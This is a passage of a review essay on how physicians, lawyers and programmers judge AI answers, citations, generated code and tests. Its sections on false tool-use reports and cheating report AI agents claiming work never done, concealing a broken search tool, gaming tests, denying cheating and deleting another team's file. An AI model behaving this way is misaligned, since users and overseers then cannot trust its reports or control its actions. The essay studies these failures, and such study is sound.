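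The researchers classified citations as supportive or unsupportive by each physician's own rating, rather than assigning them at random. Doubt about a first answer may therefore have led a physician both to read CORA's passages more generously and to switch more readily. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

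If the answer key was right, an accurate passage could not have proved a wrong answer. The physicians presumably took a passage about the right disease or drug as proof of a claim it didn't contain. The study may have made this mistake easier, because software highlighted the sentences relevant to the question and the researchers removed the source titles. But the physicians had to rate every passage before continuing, so they didn't make the mistake by neglecting to open the sources.

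Chanda and colleagues treat the fall in RSR as the main danger, but the high RSR when no citation seemed supportive was also a problem. In 75 of those decisions, either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, and CORA was right in 50 of them. By mostly keeping their own answers, the physicians avoided 23 mistakes but missed 33 corrections. When a citation did seem supportive, CORA was right in 121 of 144 such disagreements, so deferring to it was usually the better choice. But physicians then deferred almost indiscriminately, taking 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice.

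All of these questions had passed the check in step 3. CORA's own model rated the search results as sufficient for only 2,207 of the full set of 4,855 questions. Nobody knows how physicians would treat the citations on the rest, where loosely relevant passages are presumably more common.

It is also unclear whether retrieval makes the strongest models much more accurate. It raised GPT-5's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.0% on the 2,207 questions, and from 77.1% to 80.5% on a harder set drawn from case reports published after the models' training. Gemma 3, the weakest of the five models, improved from 37.5% to 60.2% on the harder set. For a strong model, citations are therefore useful mostly because readers can check the answer against them.

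### How often people look

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, 303 online participants wrote their own questions and rated their trust in each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got links that matched their answers, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

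In one study, citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant citations raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Even this was a minimal check, since it showed the address but not what was on the page. In the other answers, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one, so any extra trust came from the presence of a number.

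This makes it puzzling that random citations earned less trust overall than relevant ones. The few people who looked at the citations may account for the difference, or it may be due to chance in who was assigned to which group. When the researchers compared none, one and five citations, they treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten. This makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are.

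Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people check when they are already suspicious. Checking could also have lowered trust, since a link to an unrelated page is a good reason to lose it. Answers whose random citations were checked got an average rating of 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This would fit with checking having removed the unearned trust, but participants chose whether to check, and the comparison uses only some of the 193 checked answers.

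The experiment didn't score the answers for accuracy either, so the extra trust in answers with relevant citations may have been deserved. Kim and colleagues' participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers included links, which is some evidence that sources can help lay readers.

### Watching a model use its tools

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians trust a model more when they can see its tool use. They gave 315 exam-style cases that required an image, such as a heart tracing, to two versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. One version could search the literature, analyse parts of an image and run clinical calculators, and it displayed these steps. The other had no tools. GPT-4o, an older model, answered without displaying any reasoning. Three physicians, who didn't know which model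 was which, compared the two o3 traces and ranked the three final answers.

One case involved a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma and a pulse of 194. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first drug. With tools, it also chose adenosine at first, but then looked up the drug's safety in asthma, found a guideline warning against it, and switched to verapamil, the reference answer. Grounding is most useful in cases like this, where a physician can open the guideline and confirm the warning.

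The physicians preferred the tool-using trace in 265 cases, or 84%. In their notes, they most often attributed this preference to a citation of literature or guidelines (119 cases), followed by attention to a specific part of the image (69), self-correction (66), and use of a calculator (11).

But the tool-using version got only 110 of the 315 cases right by the study's own marking. The physicians preferred its trace in 265 cases, so at least 155 of the traces they preferred ended in a wrong answer.

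Yan and colleagues sorted the 50 traces that physicians rejected by the reason for rejection. In 21, the model searched repeatedly without making progress. It misapplied evidence it had found in 15, misread the image in 10, and left a conflict between two tools unresolved in 4. Because these figures cover only flaws that led to rejection, they don't show how often physicians missed the same flaws in traces they liked.

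The rankings are harder to interpret. Physicians ranked the tool-using version's answer first in 154 cases, and 49 of those answers were wrong. They ranked the version without tools first in about 100 cases, and 67 of those answers were wrong. Yan and colleagues count each wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, but physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even when all of them were wrong. Choosing the least bad of three diagnoses doesn't show that a physician would treat a patient based on it.

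The same problem affects "aversion", the study's term for ranking a right answer second or third. If both versions of o3 give the right answer, one of them has to rank below first. This may be why aversion seems so high for the version without tools, with 37 of its 70 right answers ranked below first. None of the physicians recorded their own diagnosis or decided whether to accept the model's, so we can't calculate a RAIR or an RSR from the study.

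The rankings suggest the physicians could often recognise a correct answer. They ranked 105 of the tool-using version's 110 correct answers first, but only 49 of its 205 wrong ones.

It is also unclear that the visible tools were what earned the trust. Tools changed the answers as well as the display, with 110 right against 70, and physicians may simply have preferred better medicine. A cleaner test would present the same answer to everyone and hide the tool steps from half of them. Three other features of the study call for caution:

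- The researchers ran the tool-using version through ChatGPT's website and the other models through the interface for programmers. They state that this introduced no bias but report no test of it, and differences in formatting could have influenced the physicians.
- Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. It counted an output as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere among up to five suggestions, which is generous to the models.
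- With only three physicians, one person's taste could have shifted the results a good deal.

Yan and colleagues used an old model on purpose, because newer ones hide many of these steps from the user.

### Reports of work that never happened

When the steps are hidden, the user has to rely on the model's own report of them. In April 2025, the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it could not run any. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Someone who knew how the system worked would have recognized that this was impossible, but to anyone else "I ran the code and got this number" sounds like a grounded answer.

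A model's statement that it used a tool is text the model wrote, whereas the software around the model records tool use only when a tool has actually run. A physician who sees "calculated with the stroke-risk tool" in an answer therefore knows less than one who sees the tool's own output.

Newer models make fewer false reports, at least in their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which testers checked models' final messages after coding tasks for misleading statements, such as a claim to have completed or verified something the model hadn't. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, made such statements four times as often as Astra. Another test gave the models tasks that called for a web search, but the search tool was broken. In the latest version of that test, Sol's final message failed to mention the broken tool 77.8%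 of the time, compared with 1.6% for Astra.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because OpenAI picked the coding tasks for their likelihood of provoking dishonesty and ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products. Sol's result is still a warning, because if an answer normally requires a search and the model doesn't mention a problem, a user will naturally assume that the search took place.

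OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks, which is closer to ordinary work. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra. Overstated confidence and exaggerated success are typical examples, but the category includes other faults, so the monitor must have found exaggerated success in less than 13.6% of Astra's tasks.

Anthropic's models seem to have moved in the same direction. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an engineering review of the company's June system card, gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. The two companies use different tests, so their figures can't be compared.

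There is little evidence that these false reports are deliberate lies. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes 16 models that worked as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment. The models produced many self-serving falsehoods, but the observers never caught one that planned to lie in its reasoning and then did so. Intentional or not, a false "all tests passed" does the same damage to someone deciding whether to use the work.

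### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have had the most public trouble with citations from language models. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

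That case was widely reported, but similar cases followed. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 proceedings around the world in which someone had relied on material invented by AI. Penalties have also risen. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. He had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it through.

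A legal citation is about as easy to check as a source can be. It gives the parties' names, a volume and a page, so a lawyer with a legal database can find out within a minute or so whether the case exists. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that people check when checking takes little effort, so these failures need an explanation.

One reason people don't check every citation is that a minute for each adds up, while any one check seems pointless. Suppose one citation in 100 is invented. A lawyer who looks one up will almost certainly find that the case is real, and may well stop after a dozen such results. Yet a brief with 30 citations would have a 26% chance of containing at least one invented case (1 − 0.99^30).

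Readers also trust precise citations because, like tidy code, they used to be better evidence of careful work. Inventing a case citation was deliberate fraud that any opponent could expose, so readers could reasonably assume that somebody had read the case, and they still tend to assume it. Chanda and colleagues similarly suggest that in medicine, a source meant to help readers check a claim can lead them to accept it without checking.

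Shared work makes this worse. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who built it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong in some way. The retired judge handling the dispute later wrote that the brief had persuaded, or at least interested, him until he looked up the decisions and found that some did not exist. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

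He caught the problem because he wanted to read the cases. A search tool that retrieves real decisions would have prevented the invented ones, but lawyers would still have the same problem as CORA's physicians, because a source can be real and on the right subject without establishing the point. To find that out, lawyers have to read the decision rather than just look up the case name, and that takes much longer than a minute.

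## How well people judge generated code and its tests

A programmer can check code by running it, without reading it. This works well for errors that change the result on the inputs she tries, but badly for security flaws, because an insecure program usually behaves normally until someone attacks it.

### Confidence in insecure code

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022) gave 47 people, most of them university students, short programming tasks with common security risks. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model that is now long out of date, and 14 to work without an assistant. Everyone could run their code and search the web.

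| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify who sent it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, one participant asked the assistant for a function that would refuse to open files outside "/safedir". The assistant wrote one that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. But the path "/safedir/../private" passes this check even though the two dots lead back out of the folder.

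Another participant received message-signing code that crashed because a line was missing. The participant fixed the crash, wrote some tests, saw the code pass and submitted it. The signatures were still insecure, probably because the code used an unsafe source of random numbers, the most common fault on this task. The code had reached the level of passing tests on the ladder of guarantees described earlier, but none of those tests checked security.

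The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. After the researchers adjusted for experience and security training, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across the five tasks, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. No single task showed a significant effect once they corrected for running several tests. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of insecure answers without AI on the database task, with 7% in the text and 21% in the results table. The share with AI was 36%, which would differ significantly from 7% but not from 21%.

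On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. Judging by the percentages, only two people without the assistant wrote insecure encryption code, so the size of that gap means little. The higher average ratings on all five tasks are better evidence that the assistant made people overconfident.

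### Security since Codex

The evidence that people often write less secure code with a model's help is mixed. *HiLDe* (2025), a paper on a coding tool, reports that related studies confirm this finding, but Perry and colleagues cite an earlier controlled study, limited to C, with inconclusive results. Their own C task also showed no clear harm, but it was a poor test of the effect of accepting generated code, because Codex often answered in the wrong programming language and nobody copied its output directly.

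None of this reliably indicates how often today's models write insecure code. Neither does the widely repeated figure that about 40% of generated code has security flaws, which comes from a 2022 test of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Current models can find security flaws that people missed, as Claude did in libexpat. Whether people notice a flaw is a separate question that depends less on the model.

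In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest insecure code and gave it to 61 students in a university security course without telling them this. For an encryption task, the model suggested a method called ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. The code ran without error, and 58 of the 61 students submitted code with the flaw, while 60 did on a second task.

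The instructions didn't include anything about security, so the experiment measured whether students would think of it unprompted. No group worked without the assistant, and some students might have chosen the insecure method on their own. Still, 51 of the students had completed security coursework, which evidently wasn't enough to make them check.

Two of the three students who avoided ECB did so by naming a secure method in their request. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, similarly concludes that assistants produce plausible code with incomplete security unless someone explicitly asks for more. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of 159 freelance developers, found no significant difference in security, or in users' trust, between the paid and free versions of Google's Gemini.

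### Judging a test instead of the code

Some researchers have proposed that models write assertions and people review them, because programmers could then read a short statement of what a program should do instead of the whole program. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. An assertion placed after a function can check the function's result every time the program runs.

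In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers can tell if an assertion written by a model is correct. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions, each with a description and a model-written assertion. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error on at least one correct result.

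The programmers correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

These figures mean that programmers approved 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones, so they were about 1.45 times as likely to approve a correct assertion as an incorrect one. If 80% of a model's assertions were correct, 85% of those a programmer approved would be correct, which is only slightly better than with no review. Of the assertions the programmer rejected, 68% would still be correct.

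### An assertion with two mistakes

Kaufman and colleagues give an example that shows why the task is hard. A function called has_close_elements takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise. A model wrote an assertion to check the result. With the names changed for clarity, it is:

```
assert (not result) or any(
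    abs(a - b) < threshold
    for a in numbers
    for b in numbers
    if a != b
)
```

The condition holds if the result is False, or if some pair of numbers a and b is closer together than the threshold. The last line is meant to stop the program from comparing a number with itself. The assertion has two mistakes, even though it looks like a fair translation of the description.

The first problem is that the test checks nothing when the function returns False, because "not result" is then true and an "or" statement needs only one true part. A broken function that always returned False would pass every time.

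The second is in the last line, which compares the values of the numbers when it should compare their positions in the list. If the list contains 3 twice, the two 3s are different elements with a distance of zero, so the function should return True for any positive threshold. The assertion skips this pair because the values are equal.

| Numbers | Threshold | Correct result | Function returns | Assertion |
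|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 2 | False | True | Raises an error, as it should |
| 1, 1.5, 9 | 1 | True | False | Passes a wrong result |
| 3, 3, 10 | 1 | True | True | Raises an error on a correct result |
| 3, 3, 10 | 1 | True | False | Passes a wrong result |

For the list 3, 3, 10, the assertion accepts only the wrong answer. A programmer who trusted it might break a working function while trying to make it pass. A correct assertion would compare elements at different positions and require the result to be True exactly when a close pair exists.

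For this function, 17.6% of participants who saw an incorrect assertion recognised it as incorrect, and 76.9% of those who saw a correct one recognised it as correct. But participants did not simply approve every assertion, since for a function that matches parentheses, 82.4% caught the incorrect assertion and only 18.2% accepted the correct one. Each percentage probably comes from fewer than 20 people.

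No participants judged assertions they believed a person had written, so the study cannot show how much of the error came from deference to AI and how much from the difficulty of the logic. Programming experience did not predict accuracy. Time may have mattered, since people spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they missed one. In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud while making 50 such judgments. Seven of the 12 judgments that drew on intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. People may rely on intuition when a case is hard, but working through a list such as 3, 3, 10 does expose an error that is easy to miss in the code.

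### Comments that leave something out

Some of the assertions came with a comment in plain English. Even accurate comments didn't make programmers significantly better at judging the assertions, though Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help.

Programmers did significantly worse with otherwise correct comments that left out a condition, such as the requirement that a list contain no duplicates, than with exact comments (p = 0.037). They were right 54.3% of the time with these incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, but that difference could be due to chance. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99). Comments that were plainly wrong or too strict had no such clear effect. The result fits the finding in *Critical or Compliant?* that readers of a model's reasoning notice contradictions far more often than omissions.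 It is tentative because the researchers compared several kinds of comment and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the assertions, and about half of those shown were incorrect by design. Current models would make fewer mistakes. Their remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, though the study has no evidence on this. All the functions were short enough to summarise in one assertion. The task would probably be harder in hospital software, where functions depend on one another and on the state of a database.

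Beginners have trouble understanding even very simple code. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave 32 students who had taken one programming course a description of a function and model-generated code. The students first predicted what the function should return for three inputs, then what the code would actually return. They got all three predictions right in 59.3% of cases from the description and 32.5% from the code.

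Half of the programs contained bugs, and the researchers reminded students that the code might be wrong. Even so, 29 of the 32 students at least once gave the intended result for code that returned something else. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias. Some of it may have a simpler explanation, which is that a student who can't follow the code has no better guess than the result it was supposed to produce.

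### When the user cannot read code

Many people who ask a model to analyse data see only a result and an explanation of the method, not the program it writes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales staff with no professional programming experience to judge eight such analyses of a fictional television company's sales. All the code ran without error, and the researchers checked that the explanations described it faithfully, so any flaws were in the approach.

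The study's conditions favoured careful checking. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8 payment. In the maze experiments, a larger reward for correct answers had reduced over-reliance.

The first ten participants found many real flaws, including technical ones, but they caught no flaw consistently. Each of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They were better at noticing faulty steps than missing ones, and many of the flaws they overlooked took no knowledge of statistics to spot. For example, one analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, and most of these marketing professionals didn't mention it.

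In a second survey, 18 new participants saw explanations broken into separate steps. For half of each person's tasks, the explanation also listed two alternatives to each step. One task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the model had tried only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw separate steps without alternatives noticed this, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs. When the explanation also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed.

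With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference like eight of nine versus five of ten about one time in seven. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the layout wasn't the only change. Elsewhere, people shown alternatives found fewer flaws on three tasks and more on four, though the extra flaws were often unrelated to the alternatives listed. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives can prompt people to think harder but can also hide a simple flaw among technical details.

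These results are more discouraging than the maze experiments because the users had a reason to check and an accurate explanation to work from. They often couldn't apply what they knew about marketing to an unfamiliar kind of analysis. A physician reading how a program selected patients for a study could have the same difficulty, even if she knows the disease well.

### How scientists check generated code

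Outside experiments, people choose for themselves how to check generated code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), scientists who write code each described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the output was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues classified 506 of these accounts, almost all from the United States.

Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code. Fewer mentioned inspecting its output (22.5%), reading the code (19.4%) or looking at a plot (16.2%). Only 7.5% compared the output with a known result, about 3% used automated tests and 2% asked another person to review the work. When the task was to fix a bug, about a third of the accounts (31 of 88) mentioned no check other than running the code, which often meant seeing whether the original error message had gone away.

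These figures probably understate how much people checked, because each scientist described a single episode from memory. The researchers also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account mentioned something like a suite of tests. The survey dates from summer 2025, when most respondents did not use agents that run and test code on their own.

Scientists' confidence in their own checking was not clearly related to the checks they reported. It was higher among those with more confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Scientists may have relied on trust instead of checking, or their short accounts may have left out what the confident ones did. O'Brien and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

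Researchers disagree about how well people can judge results by eye. O'Brien and colleagues cite one study in which professional analysts successfully checked AI-generated analyses by looking over the data, and another in which doing so made people overconfident in wrong results. An example they give suggests why both could be true. One scientist who had asked for a change to a chart described the result as "literally visually validated", which is reasonable if the change was to the colours. If the code had also dropped a tenth of the patients, the chart might have looked just as good. Inspecting the output is a good check when the error would be visible there, but the person checking may not know whether it would be.

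O'Brien and colleagues think bringing in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI matters more than whether a check is formal. This evidence can come from a hand calculation, a published result or a colleague's review, but not from asking the same model to explain its code.

### Why a passed test can mean less

An automated test is a formal check, but it may not add outside evidence if the same model wrote both the code and the test. In the has_close_elements example, suppose the model mistakenly compared values instead of positions in both the function and the assertion. For the list 3, 3, 10, the function would wrongly return False, and the assertion would pass. It would pass for every other list too, because the function would return True only when it had found the kind of pair that the assertion looks for, so passing any number of these tests would be no evidence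 that the function handled duplicates correctly.

Passing tests are weaker evidence that a program is correct if the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests, because both can contain the same misunderstanding. Bayes' rule can illustrate the size of this effect with invented rates. Suppose 80% of a model's programs are correct and correct programs always pass. If someone else's tests miss 20% of faulty programs, a pass raises the chance that a program is correct from 80% to 95%. Now suppose the model's own tests share the misunderstanding in half of its faulty programs, so they miss all of those, and still miss 20% of the rest. They then miss 60% of faulty programs overall, and a pass raises the chance only to 87%. No experiment cited here measures how often a model's code and tests share a mistake.

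A model's own tests are still useful for catching slips, such as a misspelt name, because the model is unlikely to make the same slip twice. They are much worse at catching a misreading of the question. Someone has to work out the expected answer independently to catch that kind of error, as with the faulty kidney program.

Training can weaken the evidence further. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding attempts that reach a measurable goal, such as passing a set of tests. An agent can earn that reward without solving the problem, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers for the test cases but fails on other inputs. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating.

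The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The share of runs in which an agent cheated ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The measure includes misconduct unrelated to tests, so it doesn't show how many passed tests were false. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a file that another team was using.

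*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives a more direct measure for cybersecurity problems. The 22 models tested passed 41.5% of the problems on average but actually solved only 26.1%, so about 63% of passes were real solutions. Strict instructions not to cheat made cheating much rarer but did not end it. The models could sometimes find the answers online or in the test system, so the rate for everyday programming may be very different.

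Asking the agent whether it cheated may not help. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI test on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A user who relies on passing tests therefore needs to know who wrote them, whether the agent could see or change them, and how often that model cheats.

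### Programmers who are already sceptical

Programmers do not automatically trust what a model gives them. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 advanced computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot on a large existing program. Before a lecture on the tool, their average agreement with the statement "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" was 3.18 out of 5, close to neutral. After a ten-day project, 39.4% said their trust had risen during it, and 36.6% said it had fallen.

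Those who trusted Copilot more most often mentioned correct code, while those who trusted it less pointed to incorrect code and to its need for a competent programmer. Of all participants, 36.6% said Copilot needed a competent programmer, usually because they had been forced to do part of the work themselves. Participants seem to have adjusted their trust to evidence, but the study did not measure whether the adjusted trust matched Copilot's reliability.

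However, people who distrust generated code do not always check it. In *Aware but Unprepared*, 31 of the 61 students said beforehand that they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, yet 28 of those 31 submitted the insecure encryption code. The only three students who avoided it were all from the distrustful group, which the researchers take as a sign that distrust helps. But with only three students, this would happen about one time in eight even if distrust made no difference.

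In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, experienced scientists were more confident in themselves than in the AI, while those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to be more confident in the AI. But the checks that respondents reported hardly varied with experience.

The two sets of findings are compatible because people mostly learn from experience about failures they can see. The students in Shah and colleagues' study lost trust when Copilot couldn't find the right file or handle an unusual case, because they then had to fix the problem. Code that encrypts a message insecurely or leaves some patients out of a table causes no such trouble while the programmer is working on it. Someone could use a model for years, adjust her trust sensibly after every visible failure, and still know very little about how often it makes mistakes like these.

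## What physicians and patients do with wrong advice

A physician who acts on a wrong estimate of a patient's stroke risk may never find out, because most patients don't have a stroke in a given year, whether or not they take a blood thinner. In a trial, the researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can measure how physicians respond to it.

### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use their normal reference sources and advice from GPT-4o.

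Half the physicians could consult GPT-4o's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. The graders did not know which group an answer came from.

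| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the errors made no difference to the other three, the share of correct top diagnoses in the flawed cases fell by about 29 points, from roughly 90% to 62%, so physicians still got most of them right. NEJM Clinician, a research digest, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by advice they didn't read, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

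The trial randomly assigned physicians to receive the altered advice, so the gap is the effect of adding errors to the advice, among physicians who had learned to expect errors and were free to ignore the model. But the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other group received on the same three cases.

Most of the 14-point gap could come from the loss of good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians with similar training but no access to a model scored 42.6%. Doubling the gap in Qazi and colleagues' reasoning scores, as with the top diagnoses, gives about 62% on the flawed cases, well above 42.6%. The two trials may have used different cases, so this doesn't prove that flawed advice was better than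 none, but it is a reason not to read the 14 points as damage compared with working alone.

The errors were also artificial. Qazi and colleagues planted them in half the cases, including cases the model could presumably solve. A model's own mistakes are more likely to occur with unusual patients, about whom the physician may also be uncertain.

### Good advice that goes unused

The early trials of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, pointed to the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score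 of 92%.

Physicians would have done much better by copying the model's answers, which suggests that they relied on it too little. The evidence is indirect, though, because they may not have seen those answers. The model's 92% came from instructions that the researchers had refined in advance and submitted with the full case. A physician who typed in a narrow question may have got a less useful answer.

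The scoring may also have favoured the model. Graders gave points for each relevant finding and deducted none for wrong ones, and a model can fill in such a grid more thoroughly than a physician who spends nine minutes on a case. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of a better answer were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval was 0.7 to 2.8.

A second trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, asked 92 physicians what they would do next for five patients, such as which test to order. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and those without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time physicians got almost all of its benefit. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers, the advantage fell from 6.5 points to 3.7.

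This scoring did not penalise wrong answers either, but the researchers also rated how harmful each answer could be. They found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. That is mildly reassuring, though GPT-4 could have prevented some harms and caused others without changing the overall rate much.

### A copilot that listens

A physician who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to estimate how often physicians would have done so. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. A separate AI system, the copilot, listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The physicians could see its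 suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations, but the suggestions were hidden in the other 120.

The cases were deliberately hard. After adjustment, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot visible and 62.3% with it hidden. The table shows how often their first diagnosis matched the copilot's main suggestion. The figures for correct suggestions come from subtraction.

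| Copilot's suggestion | Matched when visible | Matched when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Physicians matched 57% of the copilot's wrong suggestions when they could see them and 40% when they could not, presumably because they had heard the same symptoms and drawn the same wrong conclusion. The 57% figure therefore overstates over-reliance, since seeing the copilot can account for only about 16 points of it.

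Agreement rose nearly as much for wrong suggestions as for right ones (16 points versus 18). Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added explanations to a model's answers. In the copilot study, the rise for wrong suggestions could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference was 17 points with an interval from −3 to 37. The comparison also isn't fully randomized, because a visible copilot can change which questions the physician asks and so what it suggests.

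Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the copilot lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter of cases and raised it by 43.9 points on the hardest. The drop is weak evidence that physicians should switch it off for easy patients, because the researchers defined a case as easy if physicians without the copilot usually got it right, and each case had only about three such consultations. If all three happened to go well, accuracy with the copilot could only be the same or lower. The same problem exaggerates the gain on the hardest cases.

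Two other features of the study probably make the copilot look better than it is. Physicians without it could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes it.

### When the right diagnosis is missing

Advice can also fail by leaving out the correct answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. They diagnosed each patient three times, first from the admission record alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after reading the model's reasoning. Physicians who did not specialise in blood diseases improved significantly once they saw the list. Specialists did not, and the reasoning brought no significant further gain.

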